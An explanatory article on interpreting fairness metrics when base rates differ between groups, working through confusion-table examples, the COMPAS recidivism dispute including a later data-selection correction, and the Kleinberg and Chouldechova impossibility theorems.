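# How to interpret fairness metrics when base rates differ between groups

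## What fairness metrics measure and how base rates enter them

A fairness metric is a number that compares how a decision rule treats different groups of people. The rule might be a bank's cut-off score, a police officer's habit or a machine-learning model that predicts who will commit fraud. An analyst computes the metric by measuring some rate in each group, such as the share of people the rule selects or the share of innocent people it flags, and taking the difference or ratio between groups. The textbook chapter *Classification* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2023) recounts that researchers studying bias in educational tests had developed criteria similar to today's by the early 1970s, and that computer scientists rediscovered them decades later.

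Most of these rates depend on both the rule and each group's base rate, which is the share of the group that truly has the predicted outcome (doctors call this prevalence). It follows from simple arithmetic that when base rates differ, an even-handed rule will usually show a gap on some metric, and a rule that is harsher on one group can show no gap.

### The table behind the metrics

A person who actually has the predicted outcome is a positive, and a person who lacks it is a negative. The rule either flags a person or does not, so each person falls into one of four categories. Almost every metric is a ratio of two counts from the table of these categories.

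Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 people. The base rate is 50% in group 0 and 20% in group 1. A test flags 80% of positives and 20% of negatives in both groups.

| | Group 0 positives | Group 0 negatives | Group 1 positives | Group 1 negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 400 | 100 | 160 | 160 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 400 | 40 | 640 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 200 | 800 |

The "positive" class is the outcome a model is set up to predict, whether that outcome is good or bad. In lending it may be repayment, and in fraud detection it is fraud. Some lenders predict default instead of repayment, which swaps the meanings of false positives and false negatives. Barocas and colleagues call this a frequent source of confusion. The harm from an error also depends on what the prediction leads to. A false positive from a crime-prediction tool does serious harm if it sends someone to jail, but may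 benefit them if it leads to an offer of social services.

The metrics differ mainly in what they divide by:

| Metric | Counts | Divides by | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | positives | everyone in the group | 50% | 20% |
| Selection rate | flagged people | everyone in the group | 50% | 32% |
| True positive rate (TPR) | flagged positives | all positives | 80% | 80% |
| False negative rate | missed positives | all positives | 20% | 20% |
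| False positive rate (FPR) | flagged negatives | all negatives | 20% | 20% |
| Positive predictive value | flagged positives | everyone flagged | 80% | 50% |

The false positive rate is the metric people most often get wrong. Its denominator is everyone who lacks the outcome, whether or not the test flagged them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* entry divides instead by everyone predicted to have the trait, which gives one minus the positive predictive value. In the example, that ratio is 100 out of 500 for group 0 and 160 out of 320 for group 1, so a reader who followed the entry would report false positive rates of 20% and 50% when the test's actual false positive rates are identical. *Classification* defines the rate correctly, but its credit-scoring case study describes it as the rate of negative predictions among people who performed well, which is the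 false negative rate. Checking the denominator before interpreting a published gap helps avoid these errors.

### Which rates should match

Demographic parity requires equal selection rates. The example test's rates of 32% and 50% differ by 18 points, and their ratio of 0.64 would also fall short of the four-fifths rule that US regulators apply to hiring. Error-rate parity, which many authors call equalized odds, requires equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates, and the test meets both requirements exactly. Equal opportunity is a weaker version that compares only the true positive rates.

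Calibration within groups applies to scores instead of yes-or-no flags. It requires that, in every group, the share of people who turn out positive matches their score, so 70% of those with a score of 0.7 should be positive. For flags, the nearest equivalent is that the positive predictive value should be the same in each group, and so should the negative predictive value. The test also fails this criterion, because a flagged person has an 80% chance of being positive in group 0 and a 50% chance in group 1. This failure is not specific to the numbers chosen, since calibration and equal error rates conflict in general when base rates differ.

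Demographic parity is the only one of these criteria that an analyst can check without knowing who was truly positive. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, give this as the reason it is so common in law and official practice. For example, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights asks whether a group's share of the people selected for investigation matches its share of the population, a test that Bargh and colleagues prove is equivalent to demographic parity. In the example, group 1 makes up half the population but 39% of the 820 people flagged. Researchers often use demographic parity too. Barr, Erdelyi and colleagues (2024), in *A Review of Fairness and a Practical Guide*, found 21 recent studies that measured the fairness of a model. Eleven used equal opportunity, ten demographic parity and eight equalized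 odds, while only three compared predictive values and two calibration.

### Where the base rate comes in

The test flags 80% of positives and 20% of negatives, so a flag multiplies the odds that a person is positive by four. In group 0, the odds rise from 1:1 to 4:1, a predictive value of 80%. In group 1, they rise from 1:4 to 1:1, a predictive value of 50%. A flag is equally strong evidence in both groups, but its predictive value differs because the base rates differ.

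For selection rates, write π for a group's base rate. The rule flags some positives and some negatives, so

selection rate = π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR.

Now subtract group 1's selection rate from group 0's. To separate the influence of the test from the influence of the base rates, add and subtract the selection rate that group 0 would have had with group 1's error rates, π₀TPR₁ + (1 − π₀)FPR₁. Collecting terms gives an identity that Rivas and Frank (2026), in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, state and prove:

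selection gap = π₀(TPR₀ − TPR₁) + (1 − π₀)(FPR₀ − FPR₁) + (π₀ − π₁)(TPR₁ − FPR₁)

The true-positive part of the sum is the gap that comes from catching positives at different rates, the false-positive part is the gap that comes from wrongly flagging negatives at different rates, and the base-rate part is the gap that remains when the test performs identically in both groups and only the base rates differ. In the example, the first two parts are zero, and the base-rate part is (0.5 − 0.2) × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.18, which is the whole 18-point gap.

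When error rates differ between groups, there is more than one way to split the selection gap. If the test caught only 60% of positives in group 1, the gap would grow to 22 points, and the formula would assign 12 of them to base rates. If the formula had been derived with group 0's error rates as the reference, it would assign 18 of the same 22 points to base rates. Because the split is partly a convention, an analyst who reports that base rates "explain" some percentage of a gap should say which group served as the reference.

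Rivas and Frank's experiment shows that reducing one gap between groups can reverse another. They trained a small neural network on Adult Income, a standard benchmark where the task is to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. Without a fairness constraint, the network's selection rate (the share of people given a positive prediction) was 18.3 points higher for men than for women, and its true-positive rate (the share of high earners correctly identified) was 8.7 points higher for men. A constraint on the selection gap reduced men's lead in selection rate to 10.0 points, but the true-positive rate became 8.7 points higher for women. These are averages over three training runs with a spread of about five points, so the exact size of the reversal is uncertain. Someone who looked only at selection rates would have seen women's disadvantage shrink but missed the reversal in true-positive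 rates.

### Two anchors for a selection gap

Whether 18 points is a lot depends on what one compares it with. There are two useful fixed points.

A perfect predictor flags every positive and no negatives, so its selection rate in each group equals that group's base rate. Its selection rates therefore differ between the groups by as much as the base rates do, here 30 points. The course text *Group Fairness Metrics* concludes that a perfect predictor cannot satisfy demographic parity when base rates differ.

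The opposite extreme is a predictor that ignores all information, such as a coin toss or a lottery. It flags positives and negatives equally often, so TPR − FPR is zero and the selection gap is zero whatever the base rates. In a made-up mortgage example from Bargh and colleagues, a third of 6,000 experienced workers and a tenth of 2,000 young workers repay on time. A classifier that approves 30% of repayers and 30% of defaulters in both groups satisfies both demographic parity and error-rate parity, but it is useless to the bank. Their theorem shows that no better classifier can satisfy both when base rates differ, because with equal error rates, selection rates match only if the base rates match or TPR equals FPR.

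Any test with equal error rates that is better than chance falls between these extremes, and the better it is, the wider its gap. The example test is 60% of the way along, because its TPR − FPR is 0.6. If it improved to catch 90% of positives and wrongly flag only 10% of negatives, the gap would grow from 18 to 24 points, even though fewer people in both groups would suffer an error. Zero is therefore a poor neutral benchmark, because a useless test produces it automatically and an accurate test can reach it only by making mistakes. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (2019) gives a lower bound on these errors. Whenever a group's selection rate differs from its base rate, the difference must consist of errors. If both groups have the same selection rate, their error rates must therefore add up to at least the difference between their base rates, which is 30 points in the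 example.

A rule can produce a larger selection gap than a perfect predictor would. If everyone in one group has a 51% risk and everyone in the other has a 49% risk, a rule that flags people above a 50% threshold will flag all of the first group and none of the second. The selection gap is then 100 percentage points, even though the base rates differ by only two points and the same threshold applies to everyone.

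### What can lie behind a gap

An observed gap has three broad explanations: the decision maker treated the groups differently, the groups really differ in the outcome, or the outcome records contain errors that differ by group. More than one of these can apply at once.

A rule can treat groups differently even when their selection rates are equal. Suppose a manager equalizes selection rates by having the rule flag another 180 of group 1's negatives at random. Both groups now have a selection rate of 50%, but group 1's false positive rate has risen to 340 out of 800, or 42.5%, against 20% in group 0. In the decomposition, the false-positive part is −11.25 points and the base-rate part is +11.25, so they cancel. If a flag means a fraud investigation, honest people in group 1 are more than twice as likely to be investigated as honest people in group 0. If it means a job offer, the harm comes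 later. Barocas and colleagues describe a company that hires from two groups at the same rate, but carefully from one and carelessly from the other. The second group's hires then perform worse, and the group acquires a bad track record.

Unequal error rates do not prove that groups were treated differently. The example test is defined to have equal error rates, as a laboratory assay might, but a risk score with one threshold for everyone generally will not. In a group with a higher base rate, even the people who turn out negative tend to have had higher risks, so a larger share of them score above the threshold. This is called infra-marginality. Group averages depend on people far from the threshold, so they can differ even when the threshold is the same. *Algorithmic Fairness with Monotone Likelihood Ratios* gives conditions on the distribution of risk under which groups with different outcome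 rates must differ in error rates, selection rates and predictive values.

The base-rate term captures a real difference in the outcome between groups, but that difference may itself result from injustice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a bank whose accurate data show lower average income and wealth among Black applicants. If past discrimination caused that difference, basing lending decisions on it may compound the injustice. This is an objection to the existing inequality and perhaps to the bank's policy, and it differs from the complaint that the bank used a double standard.

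Finally, the label, the recorded outcome that stands in for the truth, may be wrong. Arrest records reflect policing as well as crime, so a heavily policed group can appear to commit more crime than it does. Sometimes the outcome is known only for people who received a certain decision, a problem called selective labels. For example, a bank never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

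Mismeasurement can produce exactly the same table as the careless manager. Suppose each group has 1,000 people and a true base rate of 50%, and the original test flags 80% of positives and 20% of negatives, so it flags 500 people in each group. Suppose also that the records capture every positive in group 0 but only a random 200 of the 500 in group 1. Measured against those records, group 1 has a base rate of 20%, a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 42.5%, because the 240 flagged people whose positive outcome went unrecorded count as false positives. No metric computed from the table can distinguish the two cases. Barr and colleagues conclude more generally that when base rates differ, the standard metrics do not show whether biased data or the base rates produced a disparity.

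A fact from outside the metric, such as an independent estimate of group 1's true base rate, would separate them. Adjusting the data is no substitute. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) reports an experiment by Sariola and colleagues, who resampled hiring data until the base rates were equal. The usual metrics then indicated parity, but checking against data from an audit study still showed a disparity of about 10%. In audit studies, researchers typically send employers matched applications that differ only in the applicant's apparent group.

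## COMPAS: a risk score judged fair and unfair on the same data

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial program that estimates how likely a person is to commit another crime. The company Northpointe created it in 1998 and merged with other firms to become equivant in 2017. Defendants answer a long questionnaire, and the software combines their answers with official records to produce scores from 1 to 10. One score covers general recidivism (reoffending of any kind) and another covers violent recidivism. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. The full formula is a trade secret.

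In May 2016 the news organization ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Its reporters had obtained the scores of everyone assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. They kept only the scores of the 11,757 people assessed before trial, because the county used the scores mainly to decide whom to release. They then searched court and jail records up to April 2016 to see who had been arrested again (ProPublica, *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*).

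The main comparison covers 7,214 of these people. ProPublica treated a medium or high score as a flag. A positive is someone arrested for a new offense within two years, not counting traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date. The table gives ProPublica's counts for Black and white defendants and the rates calculated from them.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, rearrested | 1,369 | 505 |
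| Flagged, not rearrested | 805 | 349 |
| Not flagged, rearrested | 532 | 461 |
| Not flagged, not rearrested | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| Selection rate | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |
| Negative predictive value | 65% | 71% |

ProPublica based its case mostly on error rates. Among people who were not rearrested, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been flagged. Among people who were rearrested, white defendants were much more likely to have been rated low risk. The violent recidivism score had a similar pattern, with false positive rates of 38% for Black defendants and 18% for white defendants.

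### The replies

Northpointe replied that these were the wrong rates to compare. A judge knows a defendant's score but not whether the defendant will be rearrested, so the company compared how often each label turned out to be correct. By that measure the groups look similar, with 63% of flagged Black defendants and 59% of flagged white defendants rearrested. Equivant's *Response to ProPublica* concludes that the scales are equally accurate for both groups.

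A second reply came from three criminal justice researchers. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* (2016), reanalyzed 5,278 of ProPublica's cases using a standard from educational testing, which asks whether a given score predicts the same outcome for every group. They found these rearrest rates:

| COMPAS category | Black defendants | White defendants |
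|---|---|---|
| Low | 35% | 29% |
| Medium | 56% | 53% |
| High | 75% | 73% |

The six-point difference in the low category is too big to be sampling noise, but white defendants' scores were concentrated at the bottom of the scale, so "low" covers a different mix of scores in each group. When Flores and colleagues used the exact score and adjusted for age and sex, race did not significantly improve prediction. COMPAS also ranked people about equally well within each group. In random pairs of one rearrested and one non-rearrested person, the rearrested person had the higher score about 70% of the time among Black defendants and 69% among white defendants.

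Flores and colleagues also objected to counting medium scores as flags. Counting only high scores lowers the false positive rates to 14% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants. The gap narrows from 20 points to 9, but the ratio grows from about two to almost three, so the disparity does not depend on ProPublica's choice of cutoff. Another objection was that Northpointe had developed the recidivism scales for people on probation or parole, whereas ProPublica tested them on people awaiting trial. That may be a good argument against Broward County's use of the scales, but the county did use them this way, and the error rates measure what happened there.

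Both sides were therefore right about the rates they reported. A given COMPAS score meant roughly the same chance of rearrest for Black and white defendants, but among those who were not rearrested, Black defendants were flagged about twice as often.

### How the base rates enter the false positive rates

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, connected the two sets of rates with an equation that follows from the two-by-two table. Take a group of N people with base rate p. The number of true positives (TP) is the number of positives times the share the test catches:

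TP = pN × (1 − FNR)

If the positive predictive value (PPV) is 60%, there are 40 false positives for every 60 true positives. In general, the number of false positives (FP) is

FP = TP × (1 − PPV)/PPV

The false positive rate divides FP by the number of negatives, (1 − p)N. Substituting for TP and cancelling N gives

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same predictive value but different base rates, they cannot also have the same false positive and false negative rates, except in degenerate cases such as a perfect test. Here are the Broward County figures:

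| | Black defendants | White defendants | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| p/(1 − p) | 1.059 | 0.649 | 1.63 |
| (1 − PPV)/PPV | 0.588 | 0.691 | 0.85 |
| 1 − FNR | 0.720 | 0.523 | 1.38 |
| Product: false positive rate | 44.8% | 23.5% | 1.91 |

The products match ProPublica's false positive rates. The difference in base rates alone would make the Black false positive rate 1.63 times the white rate. The higher predictive value for Black defendants lowers this ratio a little, but rearrested Black defendants were more likely to have been flagged than rearrested white defendants, which raises it again.

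To isolate the effect of the base rates, suppose both groups had a predictive value of 61% and a false negative rate of 38%, which are close to the figures for all defendants. The equation then gives false positive rates of 42% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants. The base rates alone therefore produce a gap of about 16 points, compared with an actual gap of 21. This estimate depends somewhat on the shared values, and is 15 points if both groups are given the white defendants' predictive value and false negative rate, or 17 if both are given the Black defendants' figures.

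The equation is true of any two-by-two table, including one produced by a prejudiced official who flagged people arbitrarily. Because it describes only how the rates must be related, we can't use it to conclude that base rates caused three-quarters of the disparity.

Rivas and Frank's decomposition of the selection gap is equally valid but gives a very different share. Applied to the same table, it attributes only 3.5 points of the 24-point gap in selection rates to base rates. It holds the error rates fixed while the base rates vary, whereas the exercise above holds the predictive value and the false negative rate fixed. If COMPAS's error rates had been the same in both groups, at the overall levels of 32% and 37%, base rates would have contributed nothing to the false positive gap. The difference in base rates would instead have made the predictive values differ, at 67% for Black defendants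 and 56% for white defendants.

Because the base rates differ, the groups must also differ on at least one fairness measure, and closing the gap on one measure makes another measure worse. Chouldechova calculated that, to bring the Black false positive rate down to the white one while keeping predictive values equal, the test would have to miss around 70% of the Black defendants who were later rearrested, up from 28%. The next section covers the general theorems behind this conflict.

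The gap in false positive rates can hurt people even though it follows from arithmetic. Chouldechova considers a policy in which flagged defendants get the maximum penalty and everyone else gets the minimum. Among people who do not reoffend, the average penalty then differs between groups by the false positive gap times the difference between the maximum and minimum penalties. If the maximum were 12 months longer than the minimum, Black defendants who did not reoffend would serve about two and a half months more on average than white defendants who did not reoffend. A later section takes up the moral question of whether this is unfair to them.

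She also checked whether more serious criminal histories accounted for the gap. Among people who were not rearrested, the odds of being flagged were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants. After she adjusted for age, sex, number of prior offenses and the seriousness of the charge, they were still 1.7 times as high. These factors therefore do not explain the whole gap, but the remaining difference does not establish a double standard, because COMPAS uses many other inputs and people with the same outcome and the same number of priors can still differ in risk.

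### An error in the base rates

The base rates of 51% and 39% used in the calculations so far are too high. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica made a mistake in selecting people for its two-year dataset.

ProPublica's records ended on April 1, 2016, so nobody assessed after April 1, 2014 could have been followed for two full years. ProPublica correctly dropped people assessed after that date if they had not been rearrested, but it kept them if they had. This added 998 people to the dataset, all of whom had been rearrested. Removing them lowers the overall two-year rearrest rate from 45.1% to 36.2%.

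| | Black, original | Black, corrected | White, original | White, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 55% | 59% | 49% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 45% | 23% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 28% | 48% | 49% |

ProPublica's mistake added only defendants who were rearrested, so it does not affect the false positive rates, which are calculated from people who were not rearrested. The false negative rates barely change because the added defendants had much the same scores as the other rearrested defendants. ProPublica's main finding therefore still holds.

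The mistake has a larger effect on Northpointe's preferred measure, predictive value. Correcting it lowers the predictive values for both groups, so that slightly more than half of flagged white defendants were not rearrested. The gap between the groups widens from four points to six, with flagged Black defendants still more likely to be rearrested. That is close to parity, but less close than either side thought in 2016. Barenstein notes that neither Northpointe nor Flores and colleagues spotted the mistake when they reanalyzed the data. Chouldechova also used the uncorrected rates. Her equation is unaffected, but the numbers that go into it change. With corrected figures, the gap that base rates produce in the earlier exercise is 18 points instead of 16.

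### Arrests and crimes

Even the corrected base rate measures rearrest, while COMPAS is supposed to predict crime. Police never solve most crimes. Mayson, in *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019), cites FBI figures showing that police cleared 45.6% of violent offenses and 17.6% of property offenses by arrest in 2017. Some people ProPublica counted as false positives may have committed new crimes without being caught, and some arrests may have been mistaken.

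Mayson, a law professor, separates two explanations for a racial difference in arrest data. One is distortion, where people in both groups commit the crime at the same rate, but police arrest one group more often for it, or victims and witnesses report that group more often. The other is disparity in the event itself, where the groups commit the crime at different rates. Mayson stresses that such a disparity would reflect segregation and unequal access to resources and opportunity, and would not be evidence of an innate tendency to commit crime.

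The distinction matters because the remedies differ. If arrests are a distorted record of crime, the developer should predict something measured more fairly, and if no such measure exists, Mayson argues, courts should not use the prediction. If offending really differs between groups, no adjustment to the algorithm can remove the difference. An adjusted score would miss more crimes in the group with the higher rate, and since most crime occurs within racial groups, the victims would mostly belong to that group too. Mayson would instead change the response to high scores, offering people support rather than detaining them where possible.

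Distorted arrest records could account for the whole difference between the corrected base rates in Broward County, 43% for Black defendants and 30% for white defendants, if police caught Black reoffenders about 1.4 times as often as white reoffenders. This assumes that both groups reoffended at the same rate and that there were no mistaken arrests. A difference of 1.4 times is large, but for some crimes it is easy to believe. For example, Black and white Americans use marijuana at about the same rate, but police have arrested Black people for it much more often.

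Violent crime may be different. Christopher Lowenkamp, who co-wrote the reply to ProPublica, and the researcher Jennifer Skeem have argued that arrests for violent offenses are a valid measure of offending, free of racial skew in enforcement. Mayson takes no position on this. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021) found that assaults and robberies were generally more likely to lead to an arrest when the offender was white. One possible reason is that police put fewer resources into solving less serious violent crimes against Black victims. If so, arrest records would understate Black offending relative to white offending for these crimes, the opposite of the pattern for marijuana.

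This finding is compatible with national statistics, which measure something different. They divide arrests by population, so they combine how often people offend with how often police catch them. By that measure, Black people's arrest rate for robbery in 2017 was about seven times that of white people. The 2021 study divides arrests by offenses, which isolates the chance of being caught. Only a rate per offense can show whether arrests distort the comparison between groups.

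*On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021) still concludes that variation in the likelihood of arrest casts doubt on arrest as a stand-in for violent offending. That likelihood varied widely by place and type of offense, and in the regressions even the direction of its association with race depended on which crimes were included. The general COMPAS score has a further problem because its outcome combines felonies and misdemeanors, for which arrest data may be distorted in opposite directions. The net effect in Broward County could be in either direction, and the study does not provide the local figure needed to work it out.

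None of the metrics in the 2016 dispute could have detected this kind of distortion, because ProPublica's error rates and Northpointe's predictive values both treat rearrest as the true outcome. If police were more likely to arrest Black people who reoffended than white people who did, a score could predict rearrest equally well for both groups and still overstate the chance that a Black defendant would commit a crime. Flores and colleagues wrote that differences in rearrest rates reflect the behavior of defendants and the criminal justice system, and are not a sign of bias in the test. This is a fair defense of COMPAS as a predictor of arrests. To defend it as a predictor of crime, one would need to know how much of the difference comes from defendants and how much from the system, which their argument leaves open.

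### What judges do with the scores

US courts still use COMPAS. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores at sentencing, provided the scores come with warnings about their limitations.

The effect on defendants depends on how judges respond to the scores, which comparing scores with later arrests does not measure. *Algorithms in Judges' Hands* (Bahl, Topaz and colleagues, 2024) found that the use of COMPAS in Broward County reduced confinement in every demographic group but widened the differences between racial groups. Whether this counts as an improvement depends on whether one compares each group with its own past or with the other groups.

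Mayson describes research by Megan Stevenson on a different risk assessment, which Kentucky introduced for pretrial decisions. Judges in rural, mostly white counties responded to the same scores differently from judges in urban counties with more Black residents, and white defendants benefited disproportionately from the new process. That disparity arose after the scores had been calculated, so it could have occurred even if they had been perfectly calibrated and had equal error rates.

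## What the impossibility theorems prove and what they leave possible

Chouldechova's equation applies to yes-or-no flags, but COMPAS and many similar tools produce a score first, and someone else picks the cutoff that turns it into a flag. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that even before anyone applies a cutoff, the scores themselves cannot be fair by every standard at once, except in two special cases.

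### The theorem for scores

The score in their theorem estimates the probability that a person is positive. They ask for calibration within groups, defined in the first section, and two kinds of balance. Balance for the positive class requires positives to have the same average score in both groups, and balance for the negative class requires the same for negatives. These balance conditions extend error-rate parity to scores. If the only scores were 0 and 1, the average score of the negatives would be the false positive rate.

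By the theorem, a score can meet all three conditions only if the groups have the same base rate or the data allow perfect prediction. This holds whether the score comes from a formula or a human judge, and whether or not it uses group membership. Kleinberg and colleagues even assume that the developer knows the true probability for every combination of recorded facts. Real developers know less, so the result applies to them too.

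The proof takes a few lines. Let p be a group's base rate, x the average score of its positives and y the average score of its negatives. The average score of the whole group is then px + (1 − p)y. Calibration fixes this average. If 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 are positive, their scores add up to the number of positives among them. The same holds at every other score, so the group's scores add up to its number of positives, and the average score equals the base rate:

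px + (1 − p)y = p

Balance requires x and y to be the same in both groups. Writing the equation once for each group and subtracting gives

(p₀ − p₁)(x − y) = p₀ − p₁

If the base rates differ, dividing by p₀ − p₁ gives x − y = 1. Since scores lie between 0 and 1, x must be 1 and y must be 0, so every positive scores 1 and every negative scores 0. If the base rates are equal, the subtraction gives 0 = 0 and there is no conflict. Giving everyone the base rate as their score then meets all three conditions, although it doesn't distinguish between individuals.

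The example test from the first section catches 80% of positives and wrongly flags 20% of negatives, in groups with base rates of 50% and 20%. To turn its flags into calibrated scores, give each person the share of positives among the members of their group who got the same result:

| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Score of flagged people | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Score of unflagged people | 0.20 | 0.06 |
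| Average score of positives | 0.68 | 0.41 |
| Average score of negatives | 0.32 | 0.15 |

These scores are calibrated but fail both balance conditions, by 27 points for positives and 17 for negatives. If we let x and y differ between the groups, the same subtraction shows how large the failure must be:

p₀(x₀ − x₁) + (1 − p₀)(y₀ − y₁) = (p₀ − p₁)(1 − (x₁ − y₁))

The left side is a weighted average of the two balance gaps. The right side is the difference in base rates times how far group 1's scores fall short of perfectly separating positives from negatives. In the example, both sides equal 22 points. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect.

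Whether a more accurate tool looks more or less fair depends on which criterion it already meets. Better prediction shrinks the balance gaps if the tool's scores are calibrated but, as the first section showed, widens the gap in selection rates if the tool has equal error rates.

### Any two of three criteria conflict

Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, give short proofs of a broader result about three properties of a score:

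- **Independence:** the score has the same distribution in both groups. For flags, this is demographic parity.
- **Separation:** the score has the same distribution among the positives of both groups, and likewise among the negatives. For flags, this is error-rate parity.
- **Sufficiency:** at any given score, the share of people who are positive is the same in both groups. Calibration is the special case where that share equals the score.

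When base rates differ, no score can have any two of these properties unless it is useless or perfect.

The theorem of Bargh and colleagues in the first section shows that, when base rates differ, a yes-or-no rule that meets both independence and separation must flag positives and negatives equally often. The same holds for a score at every cutoff, because each cutoff turns the score into a yes-or-no flag. Positives and negatives then have the same distribution of scores, so the score carries no information about the outcome.

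When base rates differ between groups, no score can satisfy both independence and sufficiency, not even a useless one. Suppose a tool flags 40% of each group, and in both groups 60% of flagged people and 10% of unflagged people are positive. The base rate is then 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 10% = 30% in both groups. In general, if the groups have the same distribution of scores and the same share of positives at each score, they must have the same base rate.

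Kleinberg's proof also applies to separation and sufficiency if we replace each person's score with the share of people with that score who are positive. Sufficiency makes the new scores calibrated in both groups, and separation makes their averages match across groups among positives and among negatives. The new scores must then be 1 for every positive and 0 for every negative. The original score therefore distinguishes positives from negatives perfectly, although its values may not be accurate probabilities. For example, it could be 0.8 for every positive and 0.7 for every negative.

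Matsui Smola and Smola apply the conflict between independence and separation to the popular engineering strategy of removing group information from data so that any model trained on it will be fair. If base rates differ and the modified data satisfy both properties, the data contain nothing that helps predict the outcome.

The minimum unavoidable disparity can also be calculated. For a yes-or-no decision, the gap in selection rates plus the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates must be at least the difference in base rates times TPR − FPR, using either group's rates. The example test exactly meets this minimum. Its base rates differ by 0.3 and its TPR − FPR is 0.6, so the minimum is 0.18, which equals its 18-point selection gap with no gaps in true or false positive rates.

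With ProPublica's original figures for COMPAS, the conflict between independence and separation makes a gap of at least about 3.5 points unavoidable. The actual selection gap was 24 points and the larger error-rate gap was 21, so this conflict explains little of the disparity in Broward County. Most of it comes from keeping predictive values roughly equal, which would have been impossible with equal error rates.

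### Whether a longer checklist would help

*The Pokémon Theorem* shows that an auditor cannot certify that a model is fair by testing more criteria, because no finite checklist is enough, even when base rates are equal.

In the theorem, a criterion is met when some function of people's recorded features has the same average in both groups. Demographic parity has this form because a model's decision is a function of those features. Matsui Smola and Smola represent the whole difference between the two groups' data as an arrow in an infinite-dimensional space, and each criterion as a direction in that space. A criterion is met when the arrow is perpendicular to its direction. If the groups differ at all, the arrow has some length. It can still be perpendicular to every direction on a finite list, but the criterion that points along the arrow will then be violated.

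The theorem is mathematically sound, but it counts every difference between the groups as unfairness. Suppose a lender's files include applicants' shoe sizes, which its model ignores. Men and women differ in average shoe size, so the lender fails "equal average shoe size", which is a criterion in the theorem's sense. Even a perfect predictor fails some criterion whenever base rates differ, because the features that reveal the outcome must then be distributed differently between the groups. The theorem rules out proving, with finitely many comparisons of averages, that two groups have identical data, which few people would demand of a lender.

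In practice, passing ten tests does not rule out an eleventh disparity that someone would care about. An auditor can manage this problem by deciding in advance what matters. For yes-or-no flags, for example, two comparisons settle whether separation holds. Matsui Smola and Smola also show that a well-chosen list of criteria leaves less and less disparity undetected as it grows. In the COMPAS data, two criteria left a difference too small to measure, though the researchers had chosen them for how much the data vary along them, not for their moral importance.

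Adding groups has a similar effect to adding criteria. Stewart (2024), in *The Ideals Program in Algorithmic Fairness*, considers what it would take to satisfy a criterion for every possible way of dividing a population. Only a perfect predictor is calibrated for every such division.

### Combinations that remain possible

It is possible to keep calibration and equalize only one kind of error. *On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) describes a method that starts with the best calibrated scores available and replaces the scores of some randomly chosen members of the lower-error group with that group's base rate. The scores stay calibrated but become less informative, and the group's error rises until it matches the other group's.

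This method can discard much of a test's information and widen the gap between the groups' negatives. Suppose the example test improves to catch 90% of positives and wrongly flag 10% of negatives. After calibration, positives average a score of 0.82 in group 0 and 0.63 in group 1. Equalizing these averages would require giving 61% of group 0 the uninformative score of 0.5, and the gap between the average scores of the groups' negatives would grow from 0.09 to 0.28. The method can't equalize the positives' averages for the original, weaker test. Even if everyone in group 0 scored 0.5, their positives would still average more than the 0.41 of group 1's positives.

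Pleiss and colleagues ran into the same obstacle with COMPAS when they tried to equalize the average scores of Black and white defendants who did not reoffend. This would have required making the scores for white defendants less accurate than giving them all the white base rate. The method kept the loss of accuracy small in only one of their three experiments, a heart-disease prediction task where a weighted sum of the two kinds of error was already similar for middle-aged and older patients. They also prove that no other calibrated method would produce fewer errors, given the same starting scores. For COMPAS, they prefer collecting better data on the group with the higher error.

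Reich and Vijaykumar (2021), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, found a combination that sacrifices less, in which the score must be calibrated and the decision must have equal error rates. The example test already meets both requirements. Its calibrated scores are 0.80 and 0.20 in group 0, and 0.50 and 0.06 in group 1. Flagging everyone who scores at least 0.4 catches 80% of positives and wrongly flags 20% of negatives in both groups. The average scores still differ, as Kleinberg's theorem requires, but the decision depends only on whether a score reaches the cutoff.

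Any cutoff above 0.20 and up to 0.50 works here, but at 0.60 the rule would flag nobody in group 1. Reich and Vijaykumar prove the general condition, which is that in every group the share of positives must be at least the cutoff among flagged people and below the cutoff among unflagged people. More informative data make this condition easier to meet.

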